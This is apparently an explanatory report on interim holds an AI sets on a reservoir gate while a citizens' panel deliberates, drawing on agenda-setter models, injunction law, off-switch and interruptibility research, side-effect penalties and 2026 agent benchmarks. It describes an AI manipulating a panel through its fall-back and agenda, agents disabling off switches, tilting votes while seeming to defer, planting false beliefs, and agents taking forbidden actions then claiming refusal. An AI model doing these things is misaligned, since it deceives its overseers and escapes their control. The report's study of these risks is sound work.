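Even an AI that chooses its hold in this way can influence the panel, because the hold stays in place if the members fail to agree. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models how much influence such a fall-back can have. In the model, only one official may propose a public budget, which voters accept or reject. If they reject it, a budget fixed in advance by law takes effect. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want, so he proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fall-back.

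In the reservoir case, suppose a panel of nine must decide how far to open the gate for the rest of the summer, on a scale from 0 (shut) to 100 (fully open). The members' preferred settings are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, so the median member wants 50. Members vote for whichever option is closer to their own preference, and accept the proposal if the two are equally close. Only the chair, who wants 90, may propose a setting. The AI's hold is the reversion point because it stays in force until the panel adopts something else.

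The median member wants 50. If the hold is 20, she will accept anything up to 80, which is as far above 50 as 20 is below it. The four members who want more than she does will also accept 80, so the chair proposes 80 and wins with five votes out of nine. If the hold is 45, the most he can get is 55. For any hold h below 50, he gets 100 − h or his own preference of 90, whichever is lower.

| The AI's hold | Final setting if five votes are enough | Final setting if six votes are needed |
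|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 45 | 55 | 45 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |

In this model, a nearly shut gate gives the farmers' strongest ally most of what he wants, because the members who want a moderate release will accept a large one to escape the hold. This happens even though the hold seems to favour the drinking-water authority. If the gate is instead held at 60, the chair cannot get the median member to accept more than 60 and does not want less, so he proposes nothing and the hold becomes permanent.

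Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the same point with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a project so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper version.

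The effect depends on the chair being the only person who can make proposals. If any member could propose an amendment, 50 would beat every other setting in a head-to-head vote, whatever the hold. In the model, the person who makes the proposal does not choose the fall-back, but an AI that set the hold and drafted the only option put to the panel would do both. If it wanted 90, it could hold the gate at 10 and propose 90. An operator can prevent this by letting the AI set the hold, having someone else draft the options, and allowing amendments.

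### Evidence from school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model on school budgets in Oregon. State law let each school district spend a sum based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. To spend more, the district had to win a local vote. Some districts started from a substantial base and others from almost nothing, so their fall-backs differed widely for reasons that had little to do with their current needs.

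Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, report that in many districts the fall-back was too low to run the schools, and that in some a failed vote closed them for several months. Closures were rare, but they made the threat believable. Their estimates support the model, and earlier work they review found that officials had the most power where the fall-back was no higher than the amount the schools needed to stay open.

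The simplest version of the model did not fit the data, however. If officials knew exactly what voters would accept, nearly every budget would narrowly pass at the first attempt. Only 69 of the 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971 passed one at the first attempt, with another 25 passing one at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. Some of the failures may have been deliberate, since an official who is unsure of the turnout and has several attempts can propose a high budget first and lower it if voters reject it.

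Voters also appeared to overlook much of the money their district would receive from the state, so they thought the fall-back was worse than it was, which helped the officials. A panel could make the same mistake about a hold. The AI should tell the members exactly what will happen to the gate if they do not agree, including any water that will reach the fields anyway.

In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon votes held between 1981 and 1986. They found that large districts relied on low fall-backs to get more money than the median voter wanted to spend. Oregon then changed the rule so that, from 1987 to 1990, a district that lost its vote could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to use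 the fall-back as a threat. This is the most useful result for anyone designing a hold, because the fall-back changed and officials' power changed in the direction the model predicts.

The effect may be weaker in small groups. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), a study of 544 school districts in New York State, found that large districts behaved more like the official in the model, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted. Small districts differ from a nine-member panel, but people who can question the proposer in person are plausibly harder to pressure into accepting a proposal they don't want.

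### Holds that last until someone replaces them

Romer and Rosenthal's voters decide once, but a panel that oversees a reservoir may have to adjust the gate several times, and each setting may stay in force until the panel adopts another. Dziuda and Loeper (2016) show in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* that people who negotiate under such a rule disagree more often than they would if the fall-back were fixed.

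Suppose two delegates, one for the farmers and one for the drinking-water authority, set the gate each month, and both must agree to any change. The AI's hold has left the gate shut. Heavy rain is due this month, so opening the gate would reduce the risk of a flood, benefiting the farmers by 4 and the authority by 1. Next month is equally likely to be wet or dry. Opening the gate would bring the same benefits in a wet month, but in a dry month it would benefit the farmers by 4 and harm the authority by 6.

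| The authority's choice this month | Its total if next month is wet | Its total if next month is dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to open the gate until further notice | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 6 = −5 | −1.5 |
| Refuse | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Agree to open the gate for this month only | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1.5 |

The authority refuses to open the gate this month if the new setting would last until further notice, even though both sides would gain from opening it. In a wet month, the delegates would agree to open it whatever the fall-back was. The fall-back matters only in a dry month, when they disagree, and the authority then wants the gate shut by default. Dziuda and Loeper's 2010 working paper derives the general result that each negotiator leans towards the option he or she would prefer in periods when the two sides disagree. Whoever gains from the hold in those periods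 has a reason to block changes that would help everyone now.

In the model, negotiators with almost identical preferences can fail to ever agree if they care enough about the future. This mathematical result applies to people who meet repeatedly while conditions change. Members of a panel that rules once and disbands have much less reason to behave this way.

The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is for the gate to return at the end of each month to a setting fixed in advance. The authority can then agree to open it without giving anything up later. The working paper finds that, under fairly mild conditions, such an automatic expiry leaves the negotiators better off overall. An AI that follows the advice to keep its holds short and revise them often gives the panel's members more occasions to block one another if each revision needs their consent and then becomes the new fall-back.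 It is safer for every revision to lapse back to the same setting.

A hold is stronger still when lifting it takes more than a simple majority. If a change needs six votes in the nine-member panel, nobody can alter a hold between 40 and 60. At a hold of 45, five members want the gate further open, but they are one vote short, so the AI has in effect made the decision. The six-vote rule also limits the chair, who can get only 60 instead of 80 when the hold is 20, but it does this by keeping the outcome closer to the hold.

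Another problem arises when the same people meet repeatedly. In *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, Dziuda and Loeper (2018) find that lawmakers' votes become more polarised as the required level of consensus rises. A panel that wants broad support for its final ruling can still let a simple majority change the hold.

### Deadlines, costs, reliance and signals

A hold can also decide a question without anyone voting on it. Weisshaar (2012), in *Hazy Shades of Winter*, notes that a preliminary injunction often settles a case in practice because it stays in force until a later decision removes it. The effect is clearest when the dispute is about an event with a fixed date. Suppose the AI also manages bookings for the town hall, and a panel must decide whether a campaign group may meet there on the eve of an election. If the AI withholds the booking and the panel rules after polling day, the group misses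 its meeting even if the panel rules in its favor.

Where there is no such date, one side may run out of money. *Tilting the Table* (Lanjouw and Lerner, 2001) presents a model in which differences in the parties' financing costs drive the use of preliminary injunctions. Suppose waiting costs the farmers 1 a week in loan interest and legal fees, and they have a 0.4 chance of winning something worth 10. Their claim is worth 4 on average, so if the ruling is more than four weeks away, they do better to give up at once. The authority then keeps the water without having to persuade anybody. An AI that records only the settlement might count this as a dispute resolved by agreement.

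People also make commitments that rely on an interim arrangement. If the canal runs for a month, farmers may hire pickers and sign contracts to sell the crop. A ruling for the authority on day 30 would then break contracts that did not exist on day 1, so the hold has increased the harm that the panel must weigh. Lannetti summarises one commentator's argument that judges are reluctant to depart from the status quo and treat harmful acts as worse than equally harmful omissions. Experiments on default effects have examined these tendencies. If panel members share them, they will hesitate to take the water back. Temporary arrangements can also last for decades. The British government introduced the Barnett formula in 1978 as a temporary way to adjust public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and it is still in use.

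Finally, people may read the hold as a forecast of the ruling. Litigants do this when they settle after an interim order, and outsiders can do it just as quickly. Eric Brooks recalls the American workplace-safety rule that required employees to be vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. The Supreme Court was considering only whether to suspend the rule while judges reviewed it, but the press reported that the Court had held it illegal.

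The signal is stronger when the hold depends more on a prediction of the ruling. In *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Bray argues that American courts increasingly decide interim requests on the merits alone. An AI that uses the error-cost formula has the same problem because the probability of each ruling is one of the formula's inputs. If it publishes its reasoning, the panel learns that the AI expects the authority to win, but if it hides its reasoning, nobody can check the hold. The best solution is a hold that would be right under a wide range of predictions, as the partial release is when the ruling comes on day 30. The AI can then explain its choice without forecasting the winner.

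### Tests of neutrality, and cases that defeat them

These effects suggest five tests for a hold. None is sufficient alone, and each can give a misleading answer.

Deadlines and reliance both make one ruling harder to carry out than the other. A neutral hold should therefore be symmetrically reversible, meaning that moving from the hold to either ruling does about the same damage. But a hold can meet this test by damaging both sides equally. The partial release that runs to day 60 does roughly equal damage under either ruling, yet it does the most total damage of the four measures. The operator needs a limit on the total damage as well as on the difference in damage between the two rulings.

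The two sides should share the burden of waiting so that neither gives up under pressure. A weekly cost of $10,000 could ruin a small farm in a month, while a water authority could spread it over thousands of bills, so it is better to compare how long each side can hold out with the expected wait than to charge both the same amount. Where the gap is large, the side that benefits from the hold can post a bond. Lannetti explains that American courts require one from a party that obtains an interim order.

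A fixed expiry date prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent by neglect, but what follows may be worse than the hold. Romer and Rosenthal warned about this when the US Congress was considering laws that would make federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. If a programme would otherwise end and most legislators want to keep it, the agency that drafts its budget can demand more money. Their warning seems to contradict Dziuda and Loeper's case for automatic expiry because the two differ on who makes the proposals and what happens on expiry. Suppose the reservoir hold expires on day 45 and all the gates then shut, including the intake for the town's drinking water. Nobody on the panel could accept that, so whoever drafts the only proposal on day 44 can demand almost anything.

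So the default that applies when a hold expires matters at least as much as the expiry date. People should choose it without regard to the merits, so that it does not reward the side expected to win. Oregon's safety net came close to this, because a district's spending in the previous year was not a judgement on the current proposal. Even so, a default can favour one side by accident. An old town rule, written without this dispute in mind, might return the gates to their average June position whenever a temporary order lapses. If the canal is normally dry in June, the authority can win by waiting. A coin toss on day 1 has the same flaw once both sides know the result. If the department tosses the coin only when the hold expires, neither side can rely on the result while the hold lasts.

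The timing of the ruling can also decide the dispute. If the gate is shut and the authority's allies on the panel can prevent a quorum by staying home, they can extend the hold for as long as they like. Neither side should be able to delay the ruling, but preventing that does not make the timing neutral. An impartial clerk might schedule the hearing for day 60 because the hall is busy until then, and the crops would be dead by the time the panel met. Whoever schedules the hearing has to work from the physical deadline, which here is the date the crops would die.

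An AI can itself be one of the sides. If the panel must decide whether the AI should keep controlling the gates, a rule that it continues until the panel agrees otherwise makes the AI's control the reversion point. In that case the AI should not set the hearing date, draft the options or decide when its evidence is complete.

### Whether any hold is neutral

One could object that these tests look for a neutral hold when no such thing exists. Leubsdorf, whom Lannetti quotes, observed that refusing immediate relief may deprive one party of rights that no later remedy can restore, while granting it may do the same to the other party. On this view, calling a hold neutral only hides a choice the AI has already made.

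The objection is right about strict neutrality, but some holds move the outcome less than others. In the nine-member panel, free amendment would lead to a setting of 50. With the chair in control, a hold at 20 moves the final setting 30 points away from 50, and a hold at 45 moves it 5 points. An operator therefore has a good reason to prefer the hold at 45, even though neither is neutral.

Outside a model, nobody can observe how the panel would have ruled without the hold. The department could ask each member for a sealed opinion on day 1 and for another, with reasons, at the end. A member who changed her mind because of a new report on seepage has used the interim period as intended, but if she changed it because the fields are now green, the hold has probably influenced her. People do not always know why they changed their minds, so this would be only a rough measure of the hold's influence.

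Using the measure in advance also poses a practical problem, because the AI has to predict which setting a majority will want. Placing the hold near that setting then signals the AI's view of the dispute. Last year's releases may be a worse guess, but using them reveals nothing about that view.

A neutral hold can also do too much harm. If it would leave some households without drinking water, the AI should favour the households and say openly that it has done so. When there is time, the department can ask the panel to vote on the hold itself in the first day or two, allowing amendments and letting a simple majority change the hold later. That early vote will also influence the final one, but the panel will have chosen the bias rather than the AI.

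## Mathematical models of an agent that waits, and their tests in simulated worlds

The safeguards above assume that an AI will stay on hold once its operator tells it to. Whether it has a reason to wait depends on the goals its designers gave it. An agent that is certain the canal gate should be open would only lose time by waiting a month for a panel to decide. Since 2016, researchers have used mathematical models and small simulated worlds to work out when waiting is an agent's best choice and what it should do in the meantime.

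### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with a plan and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or press the switch. The plan is worth U to the human, and a robot that is off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value U might take. The robot tries to get the human as much value as it can.

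Suppose U is equally likely to be 6 or −4. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, a human who never makes mistakes allows the plan only when it is worth 6, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 on average. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference, 2. This is the quasi-option value from the valley example, with the human's answer in place of the discovery about the plants. The incentive falls to zero if the robot already knows whether U is positive or negative.

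People make mistakes, though, so suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (1 − e) × 6 − 0.5 × e × 4 = 3 − 5e, which is still better than acting at once if e is below 0.4. But a robot that is certain the plan is worth 1 gets only 1 − e by waiting, so it does better to bypass her if there is any chance she will err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of what the human wants has a reason to wait only if she is perfectly rational. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler, unlike the car, does not know what the car should do.

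A robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. If designers make it more uncertain than that, it defers more and achieves less, and the loss grows faster when it has more actions to choose from.

The game also leaves out any loss from the delay itself. If the delay reduces the payoff by c, and the human errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 2.5 − c, and the robot should wait only if c is below 1.5. At the reservoir, c includes the crops that die during the month. An AI could therefore have good reason to wait for an operator who replies within a minute but not for a panel.

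The result also depends on the human's answer being informative. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. In the game, a robot with a better source of information no longer needs the human, and the paper acknowledges that such a robot might disable its switch, consult the other source and decide for itself. On a contested question, the panel's ruling is evidence about who should get the water, but it also settles who gets it, so an AI that defers to the panel needs to treat the ruling as binding even when it thinks it could work out a better answer.

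Later work changed the set-up of the off-switch game more than its conclusion. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem in a standard form, where chance draws the value of the robot's plan from a known distribution and only the human learns the result. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates her preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the plan's value to her. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch working only if its estimate includes some uncertainty, and even then it may not. A system that learns a single best guess of what people want, with no margin of error, is therefore poorly suited to waiting for them. The paper leaves repeated exchanges between robot and human to future work.

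### Learning that pauses do not distort

An agent that learns from experience may also learn to avoid interruptions. If its operator pauses it whenever it enters a certain corridor, it earns less reward there and may learn to stay out. Similarly, an AI that earns no reward during each 30-day hold could learn to stop referring disputes. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong proposed that agents should be safely interruptible, meaning that they neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

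*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates an earlier definition of safe interruptibility. When someone activates a trigger, such as a button, there is some probability that a substitute policy takes control of the agent. The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. The probability has to start below 1, because an agent that is always stopped at the same point never learns what happens after it, but it can approach 1 as learning proceeds.

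Only some learning methods meet this standard. Suppose the agent can earn 10 from a certain square if it acts freely and 0 if the operator takes over, which happens half the time. Q-learning estimates the square's value from the best action available there, so its estimate settles at 10. Sarsa, another method, uses the actions that actually follow, including the operator's, so its estimate settles at about 5 and the agent starts to avoid the square. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test worlds, explains that Q-learning is safely interruptible for this reason. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, and Sarsa are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes fix them.

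The argument for Q-learning covers interruptions that replace the agent's action with another one, but not those that hold the agent where it is, as a pause does. One of the test worlds has a square where the agent has a 50% chance of getting stuck, and a button that removes the risk. The agent earns the most reward by going to press the button, but a safely interruptible agent would ignore it.

### A formula for a minimal footprint

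Neither of these models covers an agent that keeps working during a hold. For that, researchers have tried to express a minimal footprint as a number. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

reward for the task − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the agent breaks the eggs but still walks around a vase in its way.

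Their measure of d is called relative reachability. It counts the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all n possible states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from s to x, and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version of R also shrinks as the number of steps from s to x increases.

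Take a room of four squares, two by two. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right. A vase on the top-right square breaks if the agent steps there, and the bottom-left square is empty. While the vase is intact, the agent can be on any of three squares. Once it is broken, the agent can be on any of four, so there are seven possible states. If the baseline is the agent standing still, the first step has these penalties:

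| First step | States still reachable | d | d, if R shrinks by 10% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 7 of 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, to the empty square | 7 of 7 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Right, breaking the vase | 4 of 7 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 0.39 |

Both routes to the goal take two steps, so the agent goes down first. If β is 10, the agent loses 4.3 points on the step when it breaks the vase. If the empty square were blocked and the goal were worth 50, the agent would break the vase.

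A simpler measure, unreachability, depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed another alternative in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They penalize any change in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals, including an improvement. This suits a holding action, since an AI that gains new powers while it waits has also increased its impact.

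### Three baselines and how they fail

As with the courts' status quo, much depends on which baseline the designer chooses. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines, each of which fails in its own way.

| Baseline | The current state is compared with | Known failure | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent began | The agent prevents other people's irreversible acts | The AI stops a household from filling its pool, to keep the water level where it was |
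| Inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing from the start | The agent undoes its own good effects | The AI stops a leak, earns its reward, and then reopens the leak because the water would have drained away without it |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action | The agent ignores delayed effects | The AI opens an upstream sluice, and by the time the water floods a field two days later, the flood is part of the baseline |

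The experiments tested these baselines on agents in small grid worlds. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. The scores are averages over 20 runs, scaled so that the behaviour the designers wanted scores 1 and the behaviour they feared scores 0.

In the first world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the sushi alone. With the starting-state baseline, agents with either the relative reachability or the attainable-utility penalty scored 0, because eating the sushi is irreversible and they removed it to prevent that. With the other two baselines, the scores were close to 1.

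In the second world, a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns the agent a reward. The agent scored 0.98 with no penalty, but 0 with a penalty that used the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability. Under that penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent did not do this with the starting-state or stepwise baselines.

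In both of these worlds, adding a penalty for side effects made a well-behaved agent misbehave. The third world shows why designers still want such a penalty. A box blocks the agent's path, and taking the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. The agent scored 0 with either no penalty or the unreachability penalty, but nearly 1 with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, whichever baseline it used.

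The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. The agent simulates and compares two futures in which it does nothing more, one after taking its latest action and one after skipping it. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, which misses any effects after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step, giving less weight to more distant steps. With this correction, the stepwise baseline avoided all three failures when combined with either relative reachability or attainable utility.

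These scores show the penalties at their best, because the researchers tried eight values of β for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored highest on a measure of what the designers really wanted. The operator of a waiting AI has no such measure to tune against. The agents also had a perfect simulator of what would have happened if they had done nothing.

A penalty can give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. In a fourth world, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses of reachability or attainable utility, but left the switch alone if the penalty counted gains as well. However, counting gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

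Doing nothing is a doubtful standard for judging the damage an agent does. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where the car will crash if the agent stops steering. If the agent is penalized only for doing worse than inaction, it can spill coffee all over the car without penalty. Similarly, the damage done by an AI that controls a reservoir during a storm looks small beside the flood that inaction would cause. A better standard would be what a careful operator does by default, but someone has to define that for each job.

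Computing relative reachability exactly requires the distance between every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a tougher test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread in complicated ways. According to the paper, both relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. Six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) ran the attainable-utility penalty in SafeLife. The original version drew its other goals at random, and learning to pursue them in so large a world would have taken far too much experience, so this version used only one. The earlier grid worlds, according to the paper, had one side effect per level, which appeared immediately, whereas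 SafeLife has many possible side effects that unfold over time, as a reservoir does.

### Working, searching or asking while a question is pending

Side-effect penalties limit what an agent may do but don't specify how it should spend the interim period. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several AI agents that share one busy person. Each agent lacks one piece of information that its task requires. In each period it can search its records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question to the person, who is available with probability a and answers at most one question per period. Each search, question and answer has a cost, and every period in which a task remains unfinished adds a delay cost.

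They prove that an agent should never sit idle while it has independent work left. It can go on working even in the period when the person is answering. Once that work is finished and its question is pending, the agent should go on searching while the person is away if

q × (η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and c is the cost of a search. The average wait for the person is 1/a periods, so the left side is the expected saving from one more search. As searches fail, the agent has more reason to think its records don't contain the answer, so q falls and the agent eventually stops searching.

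In one of their examples, w and η are 1, c is 0.1, the person is available half the time, and there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records. If it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The agent gives up after five failed searches. If the person were available on only one day in 30, with everything else the same, the agent would give up after eight. The wait is 15 times as long but justifies only three more searches, because each failure makes the next search much less likely to succeed.

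An agent can do better by asking sooner when it has other work to do. In a version where one search settles whether the records contain the answer, and the chance that they do is 50%, an agent should search first if it has nothing else to do, but if it has one unit of work left, it should ask immediately and work while it waits. The chance that the person has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%. An AI that asks often may therefore be using people's time well.

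The best order for the person to answer questions depends on all the questions waiting. In one example with two tasks, answering A before B is slightly better, with a total cost of 6.10 against 6.14. When a third task is added that only the person can resolve, answering B first is better, at 7.36 against 7.65. So no method that scores each question separately can always order them correctly. The same would be true for a panel with several referrals, which is another reason the AI should not set the panel's agenda by ranking its own questions.

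Wang and colleagues also designed a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. Always asking, without searching, cost 30.9% more than the lowest possible, and 60.1% more when the person was available only a quarter of the time. The researchers then had language-model agents choose suppliers in a purchasing exercise with a scripted person. The agents chose correctly all 640 times, so the policies differed only in cost. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with one that ignored the sharing, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks tested.

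The results apply only partly to a collective decision. In the model, all answers are correct, agents never act on a guess, and independent work never affects the question. At the reservoir, improving the forecast is independent work, but topping up the tanks with disputed water is not. The model also lets an agent withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. That makes sense for a missing delivery date but would be wrong for a dispute between farmers and a water authority, because the AI has no authority to make that ruling, whatever it finds in the records.

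### When an agent lets people pause it

The person in that model never tries to stop an agent. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, ask when an AI would let a person stop it. They design an AI whose only aim is to keep people able to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They call this ability power and measure it in bits. Someone who can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has one bit, and someone who can choose among eight has three.

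In their model of pausing, the AI can enable or disable two buttons, and one person may press them. One button pauses the AI and the other destroys it. The person has y bits of power with the AI's help and only x without it. A working button gives her one more bit, because being able to choose whether to press it is itself a form of power. The AI assumes that she will pause it with probability p whenever she can, and destroy it with probability q. If x and y are both large, the AI prefers a working pause button to none when

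p × γ × (y − x) < 1

where γ, which is slightly below 1, is the weight that the AI gives to the next step compared with the present one. The left side is the power she can expect to lose through pauses, and the right side is the one bit that the button gives her.

With y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, the limit on p is about 0.10, compared with about 0.09 in the researchers' simulation. The AI is much less tolerant of the destroy button because destruction is permanent. If p is 0.05, their approximation implies that the AI leaves that button working only if q is below about 0.001. Over most of the range they studied, the AI therefore lets people pause it but not destroy it.

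The gap y − x is the part an operator can most easily influence. If the town depends heavily on the AI, the gap is large, and an AI of this kind has more reason to disable its pause button. The water department can narrow the gap by keeping staff who can work the gates by hand. It also needs these staff for a quarantine. As a related precaution, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though it might break down at any moment, so that it avoids making people too dependent on it.

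The same objective makes the AI ask for confirmation before it obeys. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time. If the AI acts on the first command, her chance of getting what she wants, slightly reduced for delay, is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, starting again whenever her two answers differ, the figure rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it a little because it adds delay and more chances to make a mistake. The AI also has a reason to delay irreversible acts, since they end the person's chance to change her mind. It eventually obeys because a command that it never carried out would give her no power.

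These results are about toy models, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests of the approach to a companion paper. They also fix p and q in advance, so the person is no more likely to pause an AI that behaves badly than one that behaves well. A real operator would be more likely to pause the AI that behaves badly, which is much of the reason for having the button.

### Agents that learn how long to wait

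An agent may also have to wait for a process to finish, when there is nobody to ask. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) train agents to choose how long to wait and then do nothing until the time is up, without observing their surroundings or reconsidering. Training puts task performance first and, among equally good strategies, favours those with the fewest decisions. The agent therefore waits as much as it can without doing the task any worse.

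In a simulated kitchen where soup takes 18 steps to cook, the trained agent finished the job in 33 steps. It waited twice, for five steps each time, and used part of the cooking time to fetch a dish. If it had chosen a single 15-step wait instead, it would have needed at least 37 steps in all. The researchers also added waiting to agents they had already trained to play the video game Pong and to balance a pole. These agents waited well over half the time and did as well as before. In a task where a car must build momentum to climb a hill, even short waits made it slower.

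Long waits can also leave time for other jobs. A coffee-making agent took 54 steps with a simple handwritten routine, but 45 when it used a 15-step wait to fetch the sugar. Watson and colleagues warn that a side job can interfere with the main one, and that nobody has yet defined which side jobs are safe. A reservoir AI faces this problem whenever it does routine work during a hold.

The method works only if the agent can observe everything relevant, including how long the soup has left to cook. Without that countdown, it couldn't learn when to wait. A panel provides a countdown only if it commits to a date. It would also be risky to stop observing during the 30 days at the reservoir, because a storm can arrive on any of them. An AI there could safely commit to leaving the gate alone for an hour if an alarm could interrupt it.

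### What the models leave out

The models differ in who or what ends the wait, and in what the wait costs.

| Model | What ends the wait | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | One person, who answers at once | None |
| Wang and colleagues | One person, who is available by chance | A fixed amount per period |
| Heitzig and Potham, on pausing | One person, who presses buttons with fixed probabilities | The loss of the AI's help |
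| Watson and colleagues | A physical process | Lost time, if the agent waits too long |

None of these models includes a group that has to reach a decision, or an answer that depends on what the agent does while it waits. This is a serious gap because a hold can influence a ruling. Suppose an AI estimates that releasing the water is worth 1 more than keeping it. The panel will vote for release with probability 0.4 if the canal has been dry all month, and with probability 0.6 if the fields are green. An AI that simply maximises expected value would open the canal while it waits, because that hold is worth 0.6 to it and keeping the canal dry is worth only 0.4. It would still wait for the panel and obey the ruling, so it would pass a test of whether it defers to people.

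Side-effect penalties might not catch this either. Relative reachability treats a state as open if the agent could still bring it about. An AI persuasive enough to talk the panel into either ruling would count both as open, however far its holding action had already tilted the vote. Heitzig and Potham similarly criticize such penalties for measuring what the agent can do rather than what people can do. Their own objective measures people's power across whole populations, with extra weight for those who have the least. But they expect their AI might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another, if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to achieve their goals. On a citizens' panel, it might tell each member that the others were ready to compromise when they were not.

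## Experiments with language-model agents and with people

The agents in those models calculate the value of waiting before they wait. Most agents in use today run on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, which generate actions much as they generate sentences. No formula predicts whether such an agent will hold at the right moment, so researchers have to test it, as several groups did in 2026. The people who answer an agent's questions also have habits, some of which experimenters have studied for decades.

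### Whether agents stop when they should

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces for *AgentAbstain*. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or two documents that contradict each other, which means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

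Seventeen models attempted every task once. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models succeeded at 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. If these two abilities were independent, the models would get both halves right in about 48% of pairs, which is close to the actual 45.7%. So being good at the work seems to give an agent almost no help in knowing when to hold back. The models failed 19.4% of the tasks where they should act, sometimes because they stopped needlessly and sometimes because they attempted the task and got it wrong.

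The models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that would change a record, send a message or move money, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for a report. An operator therefore cannot count on an agent to be more careful when a task would change something than when it only asks for a report.

In runs where the agents should have held back, they did so and told the user 59.9% of the time. They went ahead in 19.7% of these runs. In another 17.8% they took no forbidden action but never said that they had stopped, so nobody would learn that an answer was needed. In the remaining 2.6% they took the forbidden action and then claimed to have refused. Several failures came from doing things in the wrong order. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures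 happened after the agent had seen it.

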